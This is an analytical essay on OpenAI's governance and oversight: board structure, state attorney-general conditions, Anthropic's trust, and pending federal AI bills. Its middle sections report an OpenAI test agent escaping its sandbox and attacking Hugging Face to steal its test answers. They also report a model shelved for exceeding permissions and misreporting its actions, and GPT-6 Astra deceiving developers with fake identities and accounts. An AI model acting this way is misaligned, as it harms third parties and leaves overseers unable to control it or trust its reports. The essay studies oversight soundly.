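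The problem is that nearly all the people who hold this power sit on both boards. Altman sat on both when the recapitalisation took effect. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to ensure that at least two Foundation directors did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors can ask awkward questions and report what they hear, but they cannot outvote the rest. The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, which may remind them to think about the mission but does not add anyone with a different view.

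The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This may be slightly unfair, since managers who expect the nonprofit to refuse a request may never make it, and outsiders would not see that influence. But the Foundation's board has not publicly overruled Altman since his return, so nobody outside knows whether it would.

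The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power. It can order changes to a model or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. A contract also gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

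Kolter still depends on the company for most of his information. Tasha McCauley learned about the missed safety review in India only from an employee. Kolter's right to see what other directors see would not have helped, because they had not heard about it either. The conditions also require that a majority of the company's board be independent, and that its audit and risk committee include only independent directors. These directors can ask for documents, but they first have to know that something is missing.

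The old board tried to remove Altman and failed because employees and investors took his side. A future board could explain itself better and have a successor ready first. Staff may still leave if he does, and his opponents cannot prepare for that in secret as easily as they did before 2023.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so an official elected in a state of about a million people represents the whole world in this role. The role is important because few other people have a legal right to make the nonprofit keep to its purpose.

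Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, have already changed OpenAI's plans once. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and, together with Bonta, pressed the company until it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain still called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Even so, the reversal shows that public officials can act as a democratic check on the company.

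They now have regular access to the company. Under the California memorandum, members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. It must also give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own right to choose directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense.

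These terms do much more to protect the company's structure than to ensure its candour. The events that require 21 days' notice do not include a safety failure or a decision to release a model, and neither attorney general has the power under the conditions to dismiss Altman. The agreement also depends on OpenAI's honesty. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts, and said it was "solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it. If OpenAI withheld something, California could reopen the matter, but it would first have to discover the omission.

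Neither state appears to have gone to court to enforce the conditions. The agreement sends disputes to a court in San Francisco and can end only if both sides consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to solve the same problem in a different way. Its October 2026 filing for an IPO describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five seats, one of them empty at the time. The trust holds a single share that elects a majority of Anthropic's board and carries no right to any profit. Lichtenberg lists the trustees:

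- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic's trustees may not directly own its stock. They are also a separate group from the directors they choose, whereas nearly the same people sit on both OpenAI's appointing board and the board it chooses. Anthropic's design is clearly better on this point, because trustees who become dissatisfied with the directors do not have to remove themselves.

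But Anthropic's founders have much more power as shareholders than Altman does. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, so they lose every vote in which the founders unite against them. The founders can give away nearly all their ordinary stock and keep this power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement.

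Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cannot cast the founders' share of the votes alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. These rules protect Anthropic against one unreliable founder, but less well against a group that is loyal to its leader. One of the seven founders is Amodei's sister, Daniela, and all of them chose to build the company with him.

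OpenAI's board has tried at least once to remove its chief executive. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly had to decide whether to replace Amodei, or to keep him against the founders' wishes. If they tried to replace him, employees might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, because they can do so under any share structure. The trust's power has no expiry date, but it can change if the company amends the rules.

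### Disclosure as a listed company

The filing also shows what OpenAI would have to publish. In it, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and told them that their votes would generally not affect the outcome of any decision. Such disclosure helps buyers understand how little power they have but does not increase it.

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027. After a listing, the SEC and shareholders would be better placed to deal with Altman's conflicts of interest than with safety, because securities law protects investors. It covers a dangerous experiment mainly when it could cost them money.

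### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues described the episode in a letter to Altman on 3 August, using press reports and the two companies' accounts. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting attacks, because it wanted to measure how well the agent could hack. That is a sensible way to measure hacking ability, but safety then depends heavily on isolating the test from outside systems.

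The agent exploited a software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. It took over a computer on another company's network and used it to attack Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to its own test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 separate actions. According to the letter, OpenAI did not know that its agent had escaped. OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

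Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The employees on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud computing provider Modal Labs.

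This is strong evidence of poor safety practice. OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a weaker enclosure than it thought it had, and its staff misjudged a warning. This also supports part of the older complaint that the company moved too fast for its safety work. The letter cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said the company often ran several tests at once and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

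The episode reveals much less about Altman's honesty. None of these accounts alleges that he lied about the test or knew of the June alert at the time, and the same accident could have happened under a scrupulously honest chief executive. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. OpenAI's report also included the June alert, which a company that cared only about appearances would probably have left out.

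Jackson gives a more troubling example. When OpenAI's agents accessed medical data belonging to the Australian government, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. The former directors also complained that they learned important things late. But nobody has shown that Altman decided to wait, and the company may have needed time to find out what had happened. He is responsible for how quickly OpenAI reports such incidents, but the delay raises a question about his management, not his honesty, unless he knew about the incident and concealed it.

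The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to stop this kind of test until it could run one safely. They also demanded protection for employees who report unlawful or harmful activity. If OpenAI complied, this protection could matter more than any promise from Altman, because employees can tell outsiders what a chief executive leaves out. Delaware and California, the two states that hold OpenAI to special conditions, did not sign.

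### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

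The decision hurt OpenAI. It cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. People who believe the company always puts products ahead of safety have to explain why it did this. Jackson thinks it deserves "a fair bit of credit", and that seems right.

Less flattering explanations for the decision may also be partly true. Some people would suspect OpenAI of advertising how powerful its models are, though Jackson doubts that this was the purpose, since investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a bad product, because few businesses want an agent that deletes the wrong files and then denies it. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

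On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real life. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

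Outsiders could examine GPT-6 Astra, but they have only OpenAI's account of how GPT-6.1 performed. Jackson's article does not mention the Foundation's safety committee, so it is unclear whether Kolter's committee used its power to halt the release or the company's managers decided on their own. If the committee did halt it, that would be the first public sign that its oversight works.

The decision is also weak evidence about Altman's honesty. A chief executive can cancel a bad model because of a test result and still mislead his directors about other subjects. The decision does count slightly in favour of his statements about safety, because the company did something expensive that was consistent with them.

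### Where federal law stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by early December. On 23 July, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act with several co-sponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers and replaced differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in mid-September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none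 had reached the full House by 17 September.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. All three go further than OpenAI's June blueprint, which would neither let the government block a model nor leave states free to pass stricter rules.

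Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to examine the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would do the most to reduce reliance on a company's word. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

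A rule about testing before deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the test itself caused the damage. Evaluators inside OpenAI would have needed a say in how the company ran the test as well as in what happened afterwards. The liability rule fits the case better, since Hugging Face had never agreed to take part and could have claimed compensation whether or not anyone at OpenAI had lied.

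Time is the main obstacle. Bills will lapse if they have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027.

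Meanwhile, on 3 December, the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that January dates apply to control standards and board reviews.

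Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have some informal influence over releases. An informal arrangement can take effect much sooner than a law. But the companies choose their own auditors under the accord, and a nonbinding agreement lasts only as long as both the companies and the White House want it to.
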